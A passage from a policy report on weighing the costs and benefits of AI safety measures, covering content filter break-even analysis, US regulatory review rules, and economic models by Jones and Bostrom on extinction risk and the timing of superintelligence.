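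Genest and Williams cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7 percent over ten years, which for California would mean about $400 billion a year by 2036. By their rough calculation, a rule that prevented even 5 percent of that gain would cost $20 billion a year, about 20 times the official estimate of compliance costs. The logic is sound, but the 5 percent is only an example, and nobody can tell from the forecast how much useful AI a particular rule would stop.

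A common argument for safety rules is that accidents and mistrust also keep people from using AI. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and then a self-driving taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year, after spending more than $10 billion. A safety rule that prevented the accident could have saved far more economic activity than it cost.

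An example with invented numbers can compare both arguments in dollars. Suppose AI is worth $400 billion a year and a rule permanently reduces that by 1 percent, or $4 billion a year. Suppose also that a serious accident would make people mistrust AI and cut its use by a quarter for two years, a loss of $200 billion. The rule would break even by preventing mistrust alone if it lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by 2 percentage points. Preventing harm to the accident's victims would be an additional gain.

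The Cruise case also shows why a quarter may be too high. Waymo kept running and expanded, so some of what General Motors lost went to a competitor and wasn't lost to society. Mistrust does the most economic damage when customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one and avoid both. Behnke and colleagues list consumers' trust among the benefits of California's rules, but they couldn't put a value on it. Safety rules will look worse than they are if an analyst counts the products that never appear but leaves out trust, and better than they are if the analyst does the opposite.

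## Adding unlike outcomes together

An analyst can use dollars to compare stifled products with lost trust, because both appear mostly as lost business. A teenager's distress, a stolen identity document and a small chance of a pandemic have no market price. To work out an intervention's total effect, somebody has to decide how much each of these matters relative to the others.

### Prices for things nobody sells

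Cost-benefit analysis converts every outcome into money and subtracts the losses from the gains. When an outcome has no price, economists usually estimate what people would pay to get or avoid it.

For deaths, they use the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. American agencies have long used figures of about $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million, a filter with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one death a year is worth $10,000 a year.

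The $10 million value of a statistical life applies to small risks spread over many people, which is what most safety measures change. The name wrongly suggests that economists have put a price on a person, but hardly anyone would agree to die for that amount.

*Willingness to pay* also depends on how much money people have. A hospital can offer more than a nursing student for the same answer, even if the student needs it more. The survey that valued AI tools at $183 billion a year instead asked how much money people would accept to give them up. That question usually produces higher figures, because a person's budget doesn't limit how much she can ask for.

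Costs and benefits also arrive at different times, and analysts usually *discount* later ones:

$$\text{present value} = \frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *B* is a benefit that arrives in *t* years and *r* is the yearly discount rate. Suppose a rule costs $100 million today and brings a benefit of $300 million in 30 years. That benefit is worth $39 million today at a rate of 7 percent, $124 million at 3 percent and $166 million at 2 percent. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost at 2 and 3 percent but not at 7 percent.

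The White House's Office of Management and Budget recommends discount rates to federal agencies in Circular A-4. The 2003 version uses 3 and 7 percent. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie) describes how a 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent and the final version that year settled on 2 percent. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) objects that 1.7 percent was falsely precise and came partly from years when monetary policy kept interest rates unusually low. He would use about 3 percent, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives. The British government uses 3.5 percent. Of this, 1.5 points reflect a preference for getting benefits sooner, and 2 points reflect expected economic growth, because an extra pound matters less to richer people.

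The dispute over discount rates matters little for harms that a safeguard would prevent within a few years. Even at 7 percent a year, a benefit three years away loses only 18 percent of its value.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Suppose a safeguard saves well-paid customers $12 million and costs poorer customers, who earn 40 percent as much, $8 million. The net gain is $4 million. If an analyst instead weights each dollar in inverse proportion to income, the poorer customers' loss counts as $20 million and the result is a net loss of $8 million.

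Cordes opposes including such weights in the total. He thinks the evidence for any particular weights is weak, and that a weighted total mixes up whether a rule is efficient with whether it is fair. He would report the two separately and leave the weighing to politicians. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* replies that many agencies could use weights, and that this would correct a bias against people with low incomes. That bias is real, because an unweighted total also uses weights, just equal ones. But Cordes's proposal is more useful to readers who disagree about fairness, since they can apply their own weights to a separate list of gains and losses.

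Either approach requires finding out who really pays. A company that spends money on a filter might raise its subscription price or hire fewer people, so its shareholders may not bear the cost.

Some rules exist mainly to move money from one group to another. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes two tax policy experts, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who argue that the required analysis is little use for many such rules because it ignores their goals. An AI law that made companies compensate people whose faces appear in fake sexual images could face the same problem. Because the payments would be transfers, a standard analysis would count the legal fees as a cost but count no benefit from the compensation.

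### Break-even analysis of a filter

For most AI safeguards, the benefit is the hardest outcome to price. *Break-even analysis* removes the need to guess its value. The analyst calculates how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the safeguard's cost, then judges whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

In the earlier example, a filter at its middle threshold stopped 9.5 harmful requests in a million and blocked about 5,000 legitimate ones. Suppose each wrongful block costs the user $0.50, which is one minute of time at $30 an hour. The total cost is $2,500, and

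$$\text{break-even value} = \frac{5{,}000 \times \$0.50}{9.5} \approx \$263$$

The filter is therefore worth its cost if stopping one harmful request is worth more than $263. If half the offenders succeed elsewhere and do as much harm there, the filter prevents the harm from only 4.75 requests, and the break-even value doubles to $526.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the $263 calculation.

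| Input | Starting value | Favourable value | Break-even | Unfavourable value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful block | $0.50 | $0.05 | $26 | $10 | $5,263 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 0.5% | 0.1% | $53 | 1% | $526 |
| Offenders who succeed elsewhere | None | None | $263 | 90% | $2,632 |
| Harmful requests per million | 10 | 1,000 | $2.63 | 1 | $2,632 |

The $10 figure is what the pharmacist's twenty minutes would cost at the same hourly rate.

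The value of stopping a request can vary far more than any of these inputs. Suppose the filter is aimed at pathogens, and one in a million of the requests it stops would have led to an attack that killed 1,000 people. At $10 million per death, the attack would cost $10 billion, so stopping one request is worth $10,000 and the filter passes easily. If the chance is one in a billion, stopping a request is worth $10 and the filter fails. Experts could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of 1,000, enough to change whether the filter passes, whereas a few weeks of interviews with blocked users would give a fair idea of what a block costs.

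If half the offenders succeed elsewhere, the filter does more good than harm when more than about one in 19 million stopped requests would have led to such an attack. If every input in the table takes its unfavourable value, this break-even probability rises to about one in 9,500. Someone who thinks the true chance lies between those two figures needs better estimates of the other inputs before deciding.

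Whether a filter against fraud is worth using, by contrast, depends on how common fraudsters are among the users, which a company can estimate by reading a sample of conversations. If one fraudulent letter in 100 cheats somebody out of $2,000, stopping a letter is worth $20. That is more than enough if 1,000 requests in a million are fraudulent, because the break-even value is then $2.63, but too little if only 10 are.

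An average cost per block can also hide a few very expensive blocks. If 20 of the 5,000 blocks delayed a security team during an attack and cost $1,000 each, those 20 would cost eight times as much as all the others together. The break-even value would rise from $263 to about $2,370.

### Ratios and differences

A *cost-effectiveness ratio*, which divides a measure's cost by the amount of some outcome it produces, also avoids pricing the benefit. The high threshold costs $62.50 for each harmful request stopped, the middle one $263 and the low one about $1,500. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* says this method can be appropriate when the options have the same benefits, or when policymakers have already decided to provide the benefits. The ratio can show which option reaches a target most cheaply, but not whether the target is worth reaching.

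Dividing benefits by harms causes a different problem, because the ratio ignores scale. The table assumes that stopping a harmful request is worth $10,000.

| Threshold | Value of requests stopped | Cost of wrongful blocks | Benefit ÷ harm | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $80,000 | $500 | 160 | $79,500 |
| Middle | $95,000 | $2,500 | 38 | $92,500 |
| Low | $99,000 | $15,000 | 6.6 | $84,000 |

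A company that chose the best ratio would pick the high threshold and give up $13,000 of net benefit. It could get an even better ratio from a filter that stopped one blatant request a year and never blocked anyone else.

The ratio of benefits to harms also depends on where the analyst counts a cost. Suppose the middle threshold has a privacy cost of $5,000 because staff read some of the blocked conversations. If she adds this to the harms, the ratio is $95,000 to $7,500, or about 13. If she subtracts it from the benefits, the ratio is $90,000 to $2,500, or 36. The difference between benefits and harms is $87,500 in both cases.

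Ratios are still useful for dividing a fixed budget among many separate projects, because the money should go first to the projects that achieve the most per dollar. Thresholds for one filter are not separate projects, because the company can use only one threshold at a time.

### Counting without money

Health economists often count healthy life-years. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year with an illness counts as something in between. Suppose an app withdraws its AI companions from 10,000 teenagers, and the distress reduces each teenager's health by 5 percent of full health for a month. The total loss is 10,000 × 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 42 healthy life-years. If the withdrawal also prevents the death of one teenager with 60 healthy years ahead, it does more good than harm, unless the distress lasts two months, which raises the loss to about 83 years.

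This method needs estimates of how bad each condition is and how long it lasts. It avoids valuing rich people's lives above poor people's, but it usually counts a year of life with a disability as less than a year without one, which many disabled people consider unjust. It also can't easily account for lost privacy or abandoned coursework.

Multi-criteria scoring can include any kind of outcome. Analysts score each option on every criterion, often from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, and weight each score by how much that criterion matters. The result can depend on which options are on the list.

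Suppose a company gives 40 percent of the weight to stopping harmful requests and 60 percent to letting legitimate ones through. If it compares only the high and middle thresholds, the high one scores 0 and 100, for a total of 60, and the middle one scores 100 and 0, for a total of 40. The high threshold ranks first. If the company then adds the low threshold to the comparison, it blocks 30,000 legitimate requests, far more than the middle threshold's 5,000. The middle threshold's scores become 79 and 86, and its total of 83 now beats the high threshold's 60, even though neither filter has changed.

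To prevent this, analysts can fix the ends of each scale before they see the options. They should also ask people to weigh actual changes, such as stopping 1.5 more harmful requests against blocking 4,000 more legitimate ones, because few people can sensibly say how important "safety" is compared with "access" in general.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine outcomes in a trial. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a summary of an expert meeting in 2025, criticises the common practice of counting death, stroke and heart attack as equal events. If a drug prevents ten mild heart attacks and causes ten deaths, counting this way shows no effect.

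One alternative is the Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR). Researchers, patients and doctors first agree on a ranking of overall outcomes, such as recovery without side effects, recovery with side effects, and death. The researchers assign each patient to one of these outcomes, so that the benefits and harms to the same person are counted together. They then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient did better than a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half. A result above 50 percent favours the treatment.

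The table applies this to an invented trial of a safeguard on a companion app, with 100 users in each group.

| Outcome, best to worst | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis, kept the companion's support | 80 | 88 |
| No crisis, lost the support | 17 | 4 |
| Crisis that needed hospital care | 3 | 8 |

A user with the safeguard does better in about 11 percent of random pairs and ties in about 71 percent, so the score is 11 + 71/2, or about 47 percent. Because this is below 50 percent, the safeguard appears slightly harmful, even though it prevented 5 of 8 crises. Ranking the outcomes shows only that a crisis is worse than losing support, not how much worse. Anyone who thinks a crisis is more than 2.6 times as bad (13 ÷ 5) should prefer the safeguard.

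DOOR is therefore most useful when a measure's benefits and harms fall on the same people and no outcome is both rare and disastrous. It would suit a trial of crisis messages better than an evaluation of a pathogen filter.

### What American agencies have to do

A 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of their largest rules. The government guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that this covers any rule expected to have costs, benefits or transfers of at least $100 million in any one year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in a 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

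The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews the analyses. It carried out 449 reviews in 2025, 98 of them on economically significant rules, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026). People from both sides of the old dispute over helpful side effects have led the office. John Graham, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, led it from 2001 to 2006, and Richard Revesz led it for two years under Biden.

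The requirement doesn't apply to acts of Congress, state laws or a company's own safeguards. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, an agency would have to do the analysis only when it wrote detailed rules to carry out the law.

Circular A-4 sets out how to do the analysis. In January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Stawasz writes in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that agencies are following the 2003 version, though he thinks its return may have been unlawful. That version directs agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. If an American rule stopped a model from helping criminals defraud people in Kenya, the agency would report that benefit separately. OMB explained when it introduced the 2003 version that it also requires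 a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with an effect of more than a billion dollars.

The January 2025 order also told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The combined cost of that year's new and repealed rules had to be well below zero, and from the following year OMB sets a cost limit for each agency. Among economically significant rules, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counts about two deregulatory actions for each new rule, although smaller repeals also qualify towards the ten.

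These limits apply only to costs. A rule that costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of harm uses up as much of an agency's limit as one that costs $50 million and prevents no harm. But regulations on military, national security and foreign affairs functions are exempt, so the limits might not apply to a rule that protects AI models from foreign spies.

In October 2025, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* advised agencies on how to justify repeals. It told them to use numbers where possible, as with the disposal of pesticides, and otherwise to describe the effects in words, as with the American flag on wine labels. It also encouraged them to count greater private freedom as a benefit, along with wider effects such as the boost that energy deregulation might give to AI.

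Stawasz objects, correctly, that this counts the same gain twice. If a repeal lets people buy more goods or pay less, the ordinary figures already include what that freedom is worth to them. He also argues that an agency should normally start from the original analysis with the signs reversed, so that the rule's benefits become the costs of repealing it. By OIRA's figures, the fiscal year 2023 rules with estimates of both benefits and costs had benefits of at least $49 billion and costs of at most $19 billion. Repealing them would presumably cost at least 2.6 times what it saved. An agency can still justify a repeal by showing that the original forecasts were wrong, and the memo encourages agencies to look for such cases.

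### How often the analysis stops a rule

In 2024, Luise Wöhlke concluded that these requirements probably wouldn't block federal rules on frontier AI. Agencies often write the analysis after they have decided on the rule. They quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of the 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018. Agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, for many reasons. OIRA's economists seldom prevail against a strict rule that the president wants. Courts reject about 30 percent of challenged rules, but rarely because of the substance of the economic analysis.

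The figures come from published research, but other parts of the argument rest on a few conversations. Two administrative lawyers told Wöhlke that judges seldom examine an analysis closely, and much of her account of how OIRA works comes from one lawyer who had advised it. She warns that most of her judgements are based on two to four people or sources, and some on only one.

Wöhlke set aside the independent agencies, which were largely outside the system at the time. Trump brought them into it in February 2025, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out their new duties. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and is investigating several AI companies. The second Trump administration has also brought back cost limits, as Wöhlke said it might.

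The courts have become less predictable too. The Supreme Court ended its long-standing deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws shortly before Wöhlke published her work. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that judges increasingly expect a rule to do more good than harm. In 2026, for example, a Texas court threw out an FTC rule on merger notifications, partly because the agency hadn't shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. Graham and Noe worked at OIRA under George W. Bush and admit they may be biased. A list of rules that lost in court also doesn't show what share of rules lose.

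Wöhlke is probably still right that the analysis seldom changes an agency's decision, because earlier research on many kinds of rules suggests the same. She now seems too confident about the courts. For AI rules, the cost limits and the president's preferences are likely to matter more than the analysis or the courts, since an administration that wants few new rules can choose not to write them.

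### Objections to adding everything up

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have long complained that quantified outcomes crowd out unquantified ones. Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a response to the draft of the 2003 guidance, says that officials had essentially ignored benefits that nobody could price. A recent decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supports the complaint. When the agency repealed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, it quantified the cost savings but declined to put a money value on the lost health benefits, according to the National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Many of those benefits were side effects of the limits, which also reduced other pollutants. Environmental groups and several states are challenging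 the repeal in court.

The same bias can affect assessments of AI safeguards. Break-even analysis partly corrects for it by showing how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the safeguard. The law can allow this approach. In 2013, a federal appeals court held that a financial regulator did not have to quantify how much its rule would help prevent a future crisis. But the bias can also favour regulation, when nobody can measure the value of the useful products that a rule prevents.

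Another objection is that some harms should not be traded for benefits at all. Suppose a million people would each pay $1 to make fake sexual images of people they know, and 1,000 victims would each suffer harm worth $500. The total is a gain of $500,000, but most people would still think it wrong to allow the images. One answer is that analysts should first rule out options that violate people's rights, then compare the rest. This works well for deliberate violations such as the images, but less well for risks. Any chatbot might one day reveal somebody's private information, so a rule against any chance of that would ban all chatbots. Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is again a trade-off. Rights can also conflict, as when an age check protects children by collecting adults' identity documents.

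People who distrust the method also point out that whoever does the calculation can influence the result. When the Biden administration proposed a lower discount rate, Virginia and 25 other states (2023) accused it of trying to manipulate the process. Public Citizen (2023), a consumer group, supported the change because it thought high rates biased the analysis against strong regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) notes that the 2023 changes generally made regulations look better. Officials can influence the result just as much through their choice of baseline, as California's falling estimate for security audits showed.

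Officials who decide without a written calculation can also favour their allies, and they leave less evidence of it. Genest and Williams could find the mistake in California's cybercrime forecast only because the calculation was public. Analysts find it harder to bias a calculation when they have to set the discount rate and the baseline before seeing the results, and show how the answer changes under their opponents' assumptions.

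In the law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that regulators who treat the harms of AI as risks to manage usually assume that people will use the technology, and look for ways to fix it. They may never consider whether it would be better not to use it. For instance, someone assessing software that screens job applicants will probably test it for bias and recommend adjustments, even though the employer could have kept reading the applications instead. Kaminski adds that this approach can disguise political choices as technical ones, and that it typically doesn't compensate the people who get hurt.

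An analyst doesn't have to assume that the technology will go ahead. They can include "don't use it" as an option and estimate its total effect like any other. But Kaminski is describing what regulators usually do, and the companies that commission many assessments have little reason to add that option. Her point about compensation also stands. A measure can have a large positive total while the people it harms get nothing, and adding up the outcomes differently won't compensate them.

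### A table without a total

Many of these disputes are about the weights, so an evaluator can leave the weights out, publish a table of outcomes with a range for each, and let readers do the adding. The table for the filter at its middle threshold might look like this, with invented ranges.

| Outcome per million requests | Who it affects | Best estimate | Range | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
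| Harmful requests stopped | Possible victims | 9.5 | 1–95 | Tests of the filter and a sample of conversations |
| Harmful requests that also fail elsewhere | Possible victims | 4.75 | 0.1–95 | Mostly guesswork |
| Legitimate requests blocked | Users | 5,000 | 4,000–6,000 | Blocked requests checked by hand |
| Minutes lost per wrongful block | Users | 1 | 0.1–20 | Interviews |
| Private conversations read by staff | Users | 500 | 500 | Company records |
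| Urgent medical or security work delayed | Patients, customers | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has looked |

People who disagree about the value of a life can still use such a table. If another filter does at least as well on every row and better on one, they should all prefer it. The wide ranges show where more research would help most, and the last row lists a possible harm that no one has measured yet. Readers can also see whether they disagree about facts, such as how many offenders go elsewhere, or about how much a private conversation matters.

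An author can still leave an awkward row out of the table, and a table with 60 rows would be almost as hard to use as none. Someone also has to choose a threshold, and that choice implies a price for stopping a harmful request. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 1.5 more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones. At $0.50 a block, that is about $1,300 for each extra harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one costs about $31,000 for each. A company that chooses the middle threshold is therefore acting as if stopping a harmful request were worth between about $1,300 and $31,000. If it publishes the table and its choice, outsiders can work out that range and argue about whether it is right.

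## Weighing catastrophe against delay

A company can publish its table and let readers choose the weights because, for most filters, no single row decides the result, but the risk of human extinction can. If we value each death at $10 million, the loss of all 340 million Americans comes to $3.4 quadrillion. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $3.4 billion to the United States alone, which outweighs the losses from many abandoned essays and canceled subscriptions.

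The benefits that a measure delays can be just as large. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, and only people now alive count. During a one-year delay, about 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people would die, so the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

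The total effect of a measure that slows AI therefore depends mostly on two numbers that nobody has measured. Several economists and philosophers have worked out what follows from different guesses about them.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should keep running a hypothetical AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

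Each extra year raises consumption by 10% but carries an expected loss of 1% of everything people have. The gain and the loss balance when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in that year. Jones starts from a value of about six times. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from each extra dollar.

How fast the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption depends on γ, the parameter economists use for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a year is worth (6 + ln *c*) times consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. This value reaches 10 times consumption when ln *c* = 4. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, by which time the chance of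 extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. The table shows the same calculation for higher values of γ.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplies by | Cumulative chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When γ is above 3, the acceptable risk is below 2 percent. There is no established value of γ for a choice like this, and raising it from 1 to 3 changes the acceptable risk more than settling most disputes about AI itself would.

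The acceptable risk rises again if AI also halves death rates. Extra years of life don't have the same diminishing returns as extra goods, because another decade can be about as good as the one before it. For example, someone with a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year expects to live another 40 years. Halving that chance doubles this to 80 years, so if she cares only about the length of her life, she should accept a one-time risk of death of up to 50 percent. If she discounts future years at 3 percent, she should accept up to about 23 percent.

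### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks what it is worth to make it safer. At the usual $10 million value of a statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

$$\$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = \$100{,}000$$

per person. That is more than GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000 a year. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. The calculation gives no weight at all to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

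The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \frac{\text{value of remaining life}}{\text{yearly consumption}}$$

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious guess. With a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

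Jones then solves a fuller version of the model. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, optimal spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP a year and is at least 1 percent in most scenarios. It is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

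These percentages seem inconsistent with the $100,000 figure. In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000 per person. The draft, which Jones marked as preliminary, appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption while counting ten years of spending as one. Counting all ten years of spending, the baseline case justifies none, and the claim about most scenarios probably fails too.

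The willingness to pay still holds, and it gives a simple break-even test. A programme that costs 1 percent of GDP for ten years, a total of $8,500 a person, is worth having if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for instance from 1 percent to 0.915 percent. That reduction seems modest, but nobody has shown how much any amount of spending would change the risk.

### Launching now, later or never

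Jones's first paper weighs risk against growth, while Bostrom weighs it against longer life and reaches much bolder conclusions. He asks when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if the only aim is to benefit people who are already alive.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

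$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at $p_0$ and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate $r$. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

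$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. A discount rate simply adds to both death rates. At 3 percent a year, the wait becomes 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a launch promises count for less.

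The table gives some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in years. The first number in each cell is without discounting and the second is with a 3 percent discount rate.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 29 | 14 / 76 |
| 10% | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 9.4 / 11.3 | 13.8 / 15.8 |
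| 50% | 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 1.9 |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and progress is slow but still enough to be worth waiting for.

The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, people wait 9.4 years and then launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. In the model, this is the best choice because, by then, another year of safety work would save fewer expected life-years than people would lose to ordinary deaths during that year.

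Bostrom also considers cases where safety work goes faster at some times than others. He expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study that system and use it in their research. In one of his scenarios, such a system arrives in five years. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, by 70 percent a year for the next few months, and by 25 percent a year for the year after that. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. He sums up the strategy as moving quickly to a system that is ready to launch, and then slowly to the launch itself.

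### Pauses that do harm

A formula for the best launch date assumes that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom lists 14 ways that real attempts to slow AI down could backfire. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful developers or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

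In this report's terms, these are countervailing risks, except for the lost benefits of a permanent ban. Bostrom calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate their likelihoods. The review of older risk tradeoffs found that only a few of the proclaimed tradeoffs were real, which is a reason not to assume that most of the risks he lists would happen. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to a pause.

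Bostrom's distinctions between kinds of pause are more useful than the list. A company that is ahead can use some of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but Bostrom puts the lead at only a small number of months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is harder to end and could push work into the military. An international ban with inspections could prevent that, but the enforcement might become oppressive, and there would be nowhere left to continue the work if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

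### Objections to the timing model

The most common objection is that the model leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future. Bostrom answers that he doesn't claim this perspective is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies by itself.

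That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but counting the later generations he left out changes the answer a great deal. In the example with the 9.4-year wait, suppose that the survival of later generations is worth as much as the long lives of everyone now living, and that delay does those later generations no harm. The best wait then rises to about 17 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 8 percent. If the survival of later generations is worth ten times as much, the best wait is about 39 years and the risk is under 1 percent.

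Even someone who cares about the whole future shouldn't delay AGI forever, because something else could destroy humanity first. If a year of waiting lowers the launch risk from 5 to 4 percent but exposes humanity to a 0.5 percent risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases, waiting is worth it, and it remains so until another year of safety work lowers the launch risk by less than 0.5 points. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily this kind of reasoning could make a risk of a few percent a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

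Another objection compares two deals that the simple model rates equally because everyone's life expectancy is the same in both. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everybody dies and a 3 percent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people, chosen at random, certainly die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second deal monstrous, but the first seems even worse to anybody who cares about the future, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

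Bostrom replies that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the second deal gives people equal chances but extremely unequal lives. Both distinctions are real and explain some of the revulsion, but they don't explain why the first deal would be any better. People who launched a system while expecting it to kill everyone would also be doing something to others, and the same swap works against the 19 percent risk in the later model. The objection shows that average life expectancy alone is a bad guide to such a choice.

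Critics also doubt the medical gains. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a conservative figure, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. But researchers might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, and then waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom tests this by assuming that death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a system is ready to launch. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years, this lengthens it to 6.3 years. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but he never says how likely that progress is, so readers can't weigh it against the rest of the model.

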